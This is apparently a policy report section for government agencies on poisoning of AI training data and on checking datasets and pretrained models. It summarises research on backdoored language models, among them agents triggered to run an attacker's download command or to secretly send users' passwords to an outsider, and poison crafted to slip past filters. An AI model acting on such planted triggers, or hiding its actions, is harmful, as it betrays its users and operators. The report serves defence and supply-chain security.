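The estimate is probably too high for real websites, because the experiment left out moderators and spam protection. The estimate also covers only one developer's filters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. This removed planted gibberish, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural prose remained. The attacker could not plant poison through advertisements, because the extracted text did not include them.

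### The 250-document experiment

Researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger datasets were harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets.

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of computing power, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times, for a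 total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The team had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results (how unpredictable the text was). A rise of more than 50 meant that the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while text generated without the trigger stayed coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents.

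The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, totaling 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect the largest model.

Follow-up experiments that used less computing power gave similar results. The team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The team also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

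Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would last through the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made models switch to German.

### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a pretraining backdoor with a far more dangerous behaviour, and put it through the full course of later training. They built agents that handle requests by writing commands for a computer to run. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent wrote a command that would download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

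The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. The team then fine-tuned the models on good answers, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward commands that worked. All of this later training was clean. The team trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds.

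One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The other was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of about 1,000 requests containing the file path. The average success rate in a single try was 50.9%. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figure because an agent in service may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-try figure is a better estimate of the risk on any one occasion. With the rare characters, the rates were 10.5% over 32 tries and 1.8% in a single try.

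Larger models were more vulnerable. The 32-try rate for the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion, though the three runs at 1.7 billion ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Poison written as ordinary technical prose worked far better than poison written as sample conversations, which reached 3.2% at the largest size. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter out because it has no distinctive format to search for.

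The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned agents never wrote it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries on the rare-character tasks with the trigger removed. They scored within a point of the clean models on general tests, so a capability test would not have exposed them.

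The file-path requests concerned setting up computers and software, where downloading and running a program is a normal step. The rare-character tests deliberately excluded such requests, and the trigger-free controls did not include setup requests with a different path. Part of the 92.7% may therefore come from the kind of request rather than the trigger, and the difference between the two triggers may be smaller than it looks.

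Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size for a different kind of poison. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a 0.1% poison rate, the largest model preferred the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did before fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning cut that difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the difference fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4. This poison had no trigger, which may have made it easier for ordinary chat training to overwrite, but neither study tested that explanation. Clean fine-tuning can weaken some kinds of poison, but an agency cannot count on it to remove a backdoor.

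### Whether the number or the share matters

The number of poisoned documents and their share of the training set are related by the length of the documents and the size of the corpus:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{documents}\times\text{tokens per document}}{\text{tokens in the corpus}}$$

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while enlarging the training corpus, and the attack kept working even as the poisoned share fell. Hu and colleagues set the poisoned share at 0.1%, but every model in their main experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents was fixed too. Because only the model size changed, their main result cannot show whether the number or the share determines success.

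Hu and colleagues also used shorter documents. Their lower-dose runs work out to about 200 tokens per document, roughly an eighth of the length in the gibberish experiment. At that length, their 0.1% dose of 100 million tokens was about 500,000 documents. The table puts the main runs in the same units. Its percentages are 32-try rates after all later training, while the gibberish results are for raw models.

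| Experiment | Model size | Poisoned documents | Poison tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly, gibberish | 600 million | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Succeeded |
| Souly, gibberish | 13 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Succeeded |
| Hu, file path | 4 billion | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| Hu, file path | 4 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% |
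| Hu, rare characters | 4 billion | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Hu, rare characters | 4 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Hu, rare characters | 4 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

Although 250 documents were enough for the gibberish attack, the command-running backdoor failed completely in all five runs at that dose. It still mostly failed at 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more poisoned tokens than the gibberish attack used. The agent wrote the command for only 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of individual tries. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had cautioned that the 250-document result did not prove that so few documents could install a complex behaviour, and these runs support that caution.

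Hu and colleagues' results at smaller doses also do not settle whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare characters, the success rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion, and the corpus was larger for each larger model. Neither the fixed number of poisoned documents nor their falling share would by itself produce a peak at 1.7 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and results at the full dose varied so much between runs that the peak may be due to chance.

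*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter agent to send the user's passwords and keys to an outsider once the system date reached 2026, without mentioning it in its replies. The 161 training runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the training set, and it became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data and nearly identical training loss had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

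The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Clean data did not stop the models from learning the behaviour, but it reduced how often the behaviour appeared on ordinary requests. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a bigger clean dataset gives no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their runs varied the clean data only fourfold, so the hundredfold range in the Llama experiment is stronger evidence for this conclusion.

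Models that link pictures to text behave similarly. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the poison rate constant while enlarging the dataset. The attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off, so the poison rate alone did not determine success.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, without a hidden trigger, needs much more poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted various shares of the pretraining text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage, Δ, followed a power law in the poison rate, ε:

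$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Doubling the poison rate therefore multiplies the damage by 2 to the power a. Standard smooth models of learning predict that a equals 2, which would mean that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples in the training data explain why it differed from the prediction. They compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so the number of poisoned tokens rose with the poison rate. Their law relates damage to the rate, but the damage could also depend on the number of poisoned tokens.

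The distinction matters a great deal at the scale of current training sets. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 6 trillion tokens. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, an attacker could repeat Hu and colleagues' full dose with about 500,000 short documents. If it depends on their share of the training data, the attacker would need 30 million. At Graf and colleagues' rate of inclusion, planting that many through comments would require trying about 23 billion pages, several times as many as the mix draws on.

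Wikipedia is an intermediate case. Poisoning 6.5% of the English Wikipedia text in Olmo 3's mix would supply about 175 million tokens. That is more poisoned tokens than Hu and colleagues used, but only 0.003% of the mix, about a thirtieth of the poisoned share in their training data. Editors would also very likely notice vandalism on that scale. Either route is much more plausible for a simple behaviour such as gibberish, which took 420,000 tokens.

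### How far this applies to government models

AFIR's models, at 4 and 12 billion parameters, are within the range of sizes that these experiments covered, but current models are trained on more data than the experiments used. Olmo 3's mix is about 23 times larger than the largest corpus in the 250-document experiment, and nobody has shown that the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale. Leading commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect such models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success rose with model size in their main runs, which used the 0.1% dose. However, those runs stopped at 4 billion parameters.

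The behaviours tested were also simple: producing gibberish, changing language, dropping refusals or repeating a fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoned pretraining data could teach an agent to adapt its attack to what it finds on a machine, or to insert a different security flaw into each program it writes. An intelligence service would probably want something even subtler, such as a summary that plays down one country's actions, and these backdoor experiments do not show how much poison that would take. In the closest experiment, on brand preference, most of the effect disappeared after fine-tuning.

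As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a government model through its pretraining data. The real attacks on Gmail's spam filter, Tay and VirusTotal affected systems that kept learning from the public. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning on two datasets. They found one suspicious domain in CC3M, which belonged to a reseller showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. This lack of evidence is limited reassurance, because a well-made backdoor leaves test scores unchanged and few people have searched the data for one.

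For most agencies, fine-tuning data deserves closer attention than pretraining data, because the agency chooses it and one contributor could supply enough poison to be dangerous. Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor usually needed about 1,000 examples. AFIR took 1,962 of its training questions from a single downloaded model. Those questions trained a search component, which cannot run commands, so the same attack would not have worked there. But an agency that fine-tuned an agent on a similar number of examples from one outside source would be taking more examples from that source than the attack usually needed.

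## Selecting and admitting a training dataset

Nobody can inspect a very large dataset item by item. Looking at 400 million pictures for one second each would take more than 12 years without a break. An agency therefore has to rely on choosing a good source, settling on one exact copy and recording everything that happens to it. The main official text on this is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the NSA wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists practices rather than a procedure, but those on sourcing can be arranged in nine steps.

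| Step | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the need | The agency collects whatever is large and free | Nobody can explain what part of the data is for |
| 2. Rank the sources | A familiar name replaces a check | The file names a source but gives no reason for choosing it |
| 3. Check who can write to each | The agency overlooks an indirect contributor, such as a subcontractor | Items come from people or domains that are not on the list |
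| 4. Obtain a fixed copy | The download includes broken or newer files | Two downloads of the same dataset differ |
| 5. Verify it | The hashes cover the wrong thing or come from the attacker | Usually it doesn't, because the check passes |
| 6. Quarantine it | Staff copy data out early to meet a deadline | Training files have no entry in the ledger |
| 7. Filter it | The poison resembles ordinary data | Planted test items get through, or the model later misbehaves |
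| 8. Sign it | Someone signs without looking, or steals a key | A signed version has no matching review |
| 9. Record its lineage | Staff log the original but not later edits | Nobody can match a recall notice to a file |

### Choosing the source

In the statement of need, the agency describes the task, the languages and period the data must cover, the number of examples needed and the harm that planted behaviour could do. A small dataset made for the task is easier to defend than a large general one because people can read all of it. AFIR's fine-tuning set had fewer than 7,000 examples, which three people could read in about a week. A large dataset covers more rare cases, and an agency that trains an image model from scratch may have no alternative to using one.

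The NSA and its partners advise using only authoritative sources where possible. A practical test is whether the agency can check where the data came from, who holds it and who has changed it. By that test, the agency's own records and files obtained directly from the body that produced them usually rank first. Datasets whose maintainers store the files themselves come next, followed by snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, and then lists of web addresses. Raw web crawls come last because they have no curator to notice a malicious edit and no original version to compare with. The NSA and its partners advise against using a web crawl for now if an organisation lacks the resources to check it. Few agencies could do that checking, although many will still use models that someone else trained on web crawls.

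Commercial suppliers need a different check, and *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), a summary from the Atlantic Council think tank, recommends borrowing from the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. The agency would ask who owns the supplier, whether it might be malicious or open to malicious influence, and how it protects its data.

The list of people who can write to a source should include everyone who could have changed it before the agency copied it. For web data, that means site owners, commenters and anyone who might buy a lapsed domain. Public code needs the same scrutiny. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public GitHub repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The text let users bypass the model's safety rules.

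When a dataset has no curator, the NSA and its partners suggest relying on consensus, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker then has to poison many sites instead of one. The rule works less well against comment spam, because a spammer can post the same text on another thousand sites with little effort. It also excludes rare but genuine material, and many copies of one news agency story can pass as independent confirmation.

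### Fixing the copy and checking its hash

The safest fixed copy is one that the dataset's maintainers store themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image collection whose maintainers can store the pictures because they understand them to be free of copyright. They replace any picture they have to remove with a similar one from about 25 million others. An agency should record which version it obtained, because the dataset's contents may later change slightly under the same name.

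Downloading a dataset from a list of web addresses creates its own errors. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs, this way. Common faults included incomplete files and error pages saved as images. The software wrote each download to a temporary file and renamed it only after checking that it was complete. It also kept trying new addresses until it had exactly 100,000 good images. That is convenient for research, but an agency that does the same should log every failure, because a full final count hides how many of the listed images are no longer available.

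The guidance advises using only Wikipedia snapshots that a trusted party has verified. An agency can do part of this verification itself by waiting a few days after a snapshot, then using the public edit histories to remove any edits that Wikipedia's editors have since reversed. The guidance predates Wikimedia's new exports, so its warning about timing may not apply to them.

The agency then compares hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If x is the publisher's file, x′ is the agency's copy and H is the hash function, the check is:

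$$H(x')=H(x)$$

A matching hash proves that the agency's copy is identical to the file that was hashed, but not that the file was harmless. If an attacker poisons a picture before the publisher computes its hash, the poisoned picture will still pass the check. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued with agencies from seven other countries, makes the same point about changes made before publication.

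A hash detects changes only to the data it covers. One version of LAION-5B, a list of web addresses and captions for more than five billion pictures, included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that these covered only the text of each address and caption. An attacker could therefore have replaced a picture without changing the hashes. If the hashes are stored on the same server as the files, an intruder who replaces a file can also replace its hash.

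A digital signature deals with that last problem. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly these bytes, but not that they examined them. A publisher can therefore sign a poisoned file without knowing it.

The NSA and its partners also advise data users to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data contains no known compromised material. The certificate gives the supplier a reason to check its data and gives the agency something to rely on in a dispute, but it cannot cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

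### Quarantine

Agencies should keep outside data on isolated machines until they have tested it. The eight-country guidance has included this advice since March 2026, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). NCSC-NZ says that automated tests should look for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and that the data should move to internal systems only after it reaches a basic level of security.

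Isolation matters even for plain text. NCSC-NZ points out that a model can mistake part of its data for an instruction. An agency that uses a language model to screen documents should therefore run it without internet access or the ability to change files.

Quarantine takes time and storage, so staff are tempted to skip it for a dataset that everyone else already uses. A simple safeguard is to have the training software reject any file whose hash is not in the record of admitted data.

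### What filters catch

Ordinary computer security, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption, covers a large share of the risks to AI data, including much of the risk of theft and leaks. Sherman (2025) compared these risks with existing standards in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, the full version of the Atlantic Council report, and found two main exceptions. Poisoned training data needs filtering, because encryption protects poisoned and good examples alike. Backdoors need new kinds of protection, including tests of the model itself.

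Filters work well against crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two common types of filter on a dataset in which the trigger "BadMagick" marked the poisoned examples. One compared word frequencies with those of a normal dataset, and the other asked a language model to judge each example. Both caught every poisoned example.

They then built poisoned data with no obvious signs of tampering. They took the questions in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers, and had Google's Gemma 3 answer them briefly while following a hidden instruction to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, including "British" and "sterling", and every answer in which another model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked unremarkable, such as "59°" in response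 to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Models trained on these answers still acquired the preference. The researchers asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after three treatments of the poisoned data. The judge in the third column knew the target and exactly how the attack worked.

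| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Informed judge | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

No filter in the main tests flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The versions without inside knowledge flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they barely distinguished poison from ordinary text. Another filter, trained on samples of the poison, stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

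On the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, rewording cut the attack's success by more than half for three of the four targets, though success rose for the fourth, the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the best defences marginal, which understates the effect of rewording. The experiment also favoured the attacker. Nearly all the main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, nobody tested whether human reviewers would notice a pattern, and the planted behaviour was a stated preference, which is much simpler than running a hidden command.

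Adding clean data also weakened this attack, though it did not weaken the 250-document attack. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number. Taking examples from several independent suppliers should therefore help, but not reliably, because a version of the attack with a hidden trigger worked even though half of its 50,000 examples were clean.

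Even a filter that recognises the poison may let enough of it through. If an attack needs n poisoned documents and a filter catches a share c of them, the attacker has to submit:

$$N=\frac{n}{1-c}$$

If an attacker needs 250 planted documents to get past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, the attacker must place 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be only about 0.0003% of a very large model's training text, assuming 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. The filter would still help considerably, because at the rate Graf and colleagues found for planted comments, the attacker would have to try about 190 million pages to place 250,000 documents.

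Stricter filters also discard more good data. Suppose 1,000 of 400 million pictures are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The filter would remove 990 poisoned pictures and about four million good ones. The NSA and its partners call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and ask suppliers for evidence that their methods work.

An agency can gather some evidence of its own by planting known bad examples and checking that the filter removes them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this mainly to detect tampering with the filter. They also advise keeping the filter's design confidential so that attackers cannot practise against it, but secrecy also means fewer people can find its faults.

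For important systems, NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different datasets and comparing their answers. If the model trained on one supplier's data behaves differently from the others, the agency can investigate that supplier. The method works without anyone having to recognise a poisoned example, so it is a sensible addition where filters are weak. However, it requires several training runs and fails if every dataset contains the same poison.

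### Outside labels and machine-written examples

Many agencies pay outside firms to label pictures or write example answers. A dishonest labeller can make a model learn the wrong thing by changing only the labels, without access to the pictures' source. Banerjee and Aarne advise scrutinising data from such firms more closely, but say researchers still need to work out how a supplier could prove its data is sound.

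Comparing two people's labels is a limited way to detect sabotage, because honest people also disagree. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled the apparent gender and ethnicity of people in 648 images. Their agreement score for ethnicity was 0.654, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A careful saboteur could hide false labels among disagreements like these. Disagreement is a better warning sign on clearer questions, such as whether a vehicle is a truck or a tank.

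An agency can mix in items whose correct labels it already knows, send the most sensitive items to two firms, and record who labelled each item. The record is most useful if a labeller later proves dishonest, because the agency can then remove that person's work and keep the rest.

Training examples written by another model are cheap and contain no citizens' data, but they make that model a supplier, which is easy to forget. NCSC-NZ recommends preferring real data to generated data, mainly to avoid bias. Banerjee and Aarne advise recording which model wrote each example. They cite earlier research in which hidden traits passed only between models built on the same base model, which would make it safer to use examples from a different model family. Phantom Transfer weakens the case for relying on a different family, since training on answers from Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of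 OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Knowing which model generated the examples is also not enough to rule out poisoning. In those experiments, the poison came from a hidden instruction to an unaltered Gemma 3, so checking the model's hash would not have revealed it. An agency that generates its own examples, as AFIR did, at least controls the instructions. An agency that buys examples should ask the supplier for the full instructions along with the model's name and version, though it may have no way to confirm that the supplier has disclosed everything.

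### Signatures and the ledger

The agency should sign the data twice, once on arrival and again after filtering. The first signature preserves evidence of what the supplier delivered, and the second identifies the version that engineers may use. The NSA and its partners recommend that anyone who later changes the data sign the new version, using signature methods expected to withstand future quantum computers.

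The signatures belong in a provenance ledger, a signed record where staff can add entries but cannot change old ones. If someone crops a picture and keeps the result, the cropped version gets a new entry and the original stays. Before each training run, the software checks the certificate of the database that holds the data. If the check fails, the agency stops the run and audits the whole database.

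Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring two people to approve each change and storing the data on write-once drives. They admit that these measures slow work down, and a small agency may reasonably reserve the strictest ones for its most sensitive systems. Even a plain log is useful, as long as the people who edit the data cannot edit the log.

### Admitting 400 million pictures

Suppose an agency wants to train an image model from a list of 400 million web addresses, each with a caption. The estimates here scale up measurements of real datasets, mainly LAION-400M, and a real agency would have to measure its own list. The agency would first remove duplicate addresses so that it doesn't count one replaced picture several times. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports about 148 million duplicates among the 1.39 billion addresses in another list, DataComp-1B.

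The agency would next count the missing pictures. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy of LAION-400M from September 2022, about a year after the list came out, which contained 90.7% of the original pairs. At that rate, the agency would be missing 37 million pictures and have 363 million left. Older lists have more missing pictures. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that, by April 2026, a crawl had fetched 76.1% of the DataComp addresses it had tried. Only 39.6% yielded usable pictures, mostly because the others were too small.

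The loss is not quite random. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* found that the missing pictures were slightly larger on average and contained slightly more faces.

A missing image may reappear because someone has bought its domain, so retrying failed downloads later, as engineers often do, is risky. Carlini and colleagues found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 2.8 million, were on expired domains. The agency should accept an image that reappears only if its hash matches the original's.

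Carlini and colleagues compared numerical summaries of LAION-400M's pictures from 2021 and August 2022, and found that a much larger number, 183 million of 408 million, had changed at least slightly. Exact hashes are a stricter test. If the agency's 363 million pictures matched their hashes as rarely as CC3M's did (38%), 138 million would pass and 225 million would fail.

To find re-registered domains, the agency compares each domain's latest registration date with the date of the list. A later date justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the domain has a new owner. Carlini and colleagues found two CC3M domains that seemed to have changed owners but still belonged to the original ones, who had let their registrations lapse and re-encoded the pictures.

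| Result of the check | Estimated number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 37 million | Drop; accept later only with a matching hash |
| Present, hash matches | 138 million | Send to quarantine and filtering |
| Present, hash differs, same domain owner | Probably most of 225 million | Drop for sensitive uses |
| Present, hash differs, domain re-registered | Part of the same 225 million | Drop and investigate the domain |

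Engineers who lose almost two-thirds of the list will want to keep pictures that have only been resized. Perceptual hashes would allow this because they stay the same after small changes. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash, so these hashes are suitable only for low-risk uses, and only where the domain has not changed owners.

Spot checks are not enough, because they can easily miss a small number of poisoned images. If the 1,000 poisoned images from Carlini and colleagues' experiment were hidden among the 225 million changed images, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 4% chance of including at least one.

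The agency should also ask when the maintainers computed their hashes. Nobody saved LAION-400M's original picture files, so the hashes its maintainers added presumably came from a later download. Any picture that an attacker had replaced before that download would pass the check. If the remaining 138 million pictures are too few, or the hashes too recent, the agency should return to its ranking of sources rather than relax the check.

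### Recalling data after training

Lineage records are most useful when someone discovers a problem after the agency has trained a model. The revision of LAION-5B shows how a dataset recall can begin. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION worked with child-protection organisations to compare the dataset with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal pictures and web addresses. They found and removed 2,236 links without opening the pictures. These links made up about one in every 2.6 million entries, too few for an ordinary inspection to find.

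An agency that had trained on the old list would need to find its own copies. Matching the published hashes against its training files might find nothing, because LAION-400M's standard preparation shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, which changes the hash. The ledger solves this by linking each resized file to the hash and address of its original. For every item, it should therefore hold:

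- the address, the time of download and the hash of the original;
- the supplier, the labeller or the model that produced it, with any instructions;
- every later change, with the hash of the new file and the name of the person responsible;
- the filters it passed, and the datasets and models that used it.

With these entries, the agency can trace a recall notice to the original, every altered copy and each model trained on any of them. It then deletes the files, signs a new version of the dataset and keeps their hashes to block the same material from being readmitted. The NSA and its partners prefer append-only ledgers, but accept that agencies sometimes have to delete old material.

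Deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The agency must decide whether to retrain the model, withdraw it or restrict its use, based on what the model could have learned from the file. A few mislabelled pictures may not justify retraining, but a thousand examples from a supplier that turns out to be hostile probably would.

Sometimes an agency first notices a problem in the model's behaviour and has to trace it back to the data. Banerjee and Aarne list methods for tracing a behaviour to individual training examples, but describe data auditing overall as badly underdeveloped. An agency with a ledger can run a cruder test by retraining the model without one supplier's data and checking whether the behaviour disappears. If the system is as quick to fine-tune as AFIR's, the agency could repeat this for every supplier in a few days.

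## Selecting a pretrained model and testing it for planted behaviour

A provenance ledger covers only the data an agency chose itself. Most agencies start from a model that somebody else trained, so they cannot filter, sign or recall its training text. They have to judge the model by its documentation, files and behaviour in tests.

### What an agency inherits

An agency that downloads a model inherits whatever earlier training put into its parameters, including knowledge, mistakes, topics the model avoids and any backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from those same parameters, so the faults carry over along with the skills.

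The name on a model may not reveal where it came from. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that the model hub Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, meaning models made by altering Qwen or another derivative of it. An official who picks a model with a familiar European name may be running Alibaba's parameters with a little extra training. The agency should record the original base model, each later round of training or compression, and who carried it out. If the uploader cannot supply this information, the agency is better off using the original base model.

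Makers usually publish a model card, a short document that gives a model's size, intended uses and test scores, and sometimes describes its training data. An investigator who hears of a poisoned web page can check whether a fully documented model such as Olmo 3 trained on it, but users of Gemma 3 cannot make this check. Even full documentation contains no warning about poisoned data that the maker never noticed.

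Test scores are easier to check. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models for the American government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on one science test and one mathematics test. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Public test questions may have been in a model's training data, so an agency learns more from questions drawn from its own work, like the 300 that AFIR used to compare search models.

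### Confirming that the files are genuine

Anyone can upload an altered copy of a well-known model under a similar name. An agency can check that it has the original as follows:

1. Follow the link from the maker's own website to its account on the model hub, rather than searching the hub by name.
2. Record the exact revision, because the maker can later replace files under the same name.
3. Download every file, including the weights, the configuration, any scripts and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
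4. Compute each file's hash and compare it with a hash or signature that the maker published somewhere other than the hub.
5. Run some of the maker's published tests, to catch a damaged file or a wrong setting.
6. Sign the verified set, store it internally and block systems from loading models from anywhere else.

If the maker publishes no hashes outside the hub, the agency can compare copies it downloaded on different dates. This would reveal a recent swap, but not an altered file that the hub had served all along.

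Many users run compressed models, which store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. Compression changes a file's hash, so an agency cannot verify a third party's compressed copy against the maker's release. The agency should verify the original, compress it itself, and test the compressed version, since that is the one staff will use.

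The small text files that come with a model need the same checks as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines the wrapper (a script that builds the prompt and formats the answer) and the configuration file that holds its settings. The attacker leaves an official model's weights untouched, changes these two files and uploads the bundle again. In the demonstration, the wrapper contained a hidden marker and the configuration file contained two hashes. When both hashes matched, the wrapper altered the answer after the model had produced it. The attack worked across 15 models, and checking only the weights would not have detected it.

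The best-hidden version of this attack needs a secret key on the victim's machine, so a complete outsider would struggle to use it. Simpler versions relied on the wrapper or the configuration file alone, and they were easy to spot on inspection. An agency can defend itself by hashing every file and having an engineer read the short ones. (Some model files can also carry malicious code, which calls for ordinary software security.)

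As with datasets, none of these checks would reveal anything planted before the maker released the files.

### What government tests of Chinese models found

Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and American officials have been suspicious of them. In September 2025 NIST announced that CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and had also faulted them for censorship. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation found faults in particular models, but it could not show that every foreign model shares them or that anyone planted them.

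Some faults depend on how a person uses the model. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its censorship rate in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. An agency that tested such a model only in English would miss most of the problem. AFIR would need to run its own test in Romanian.

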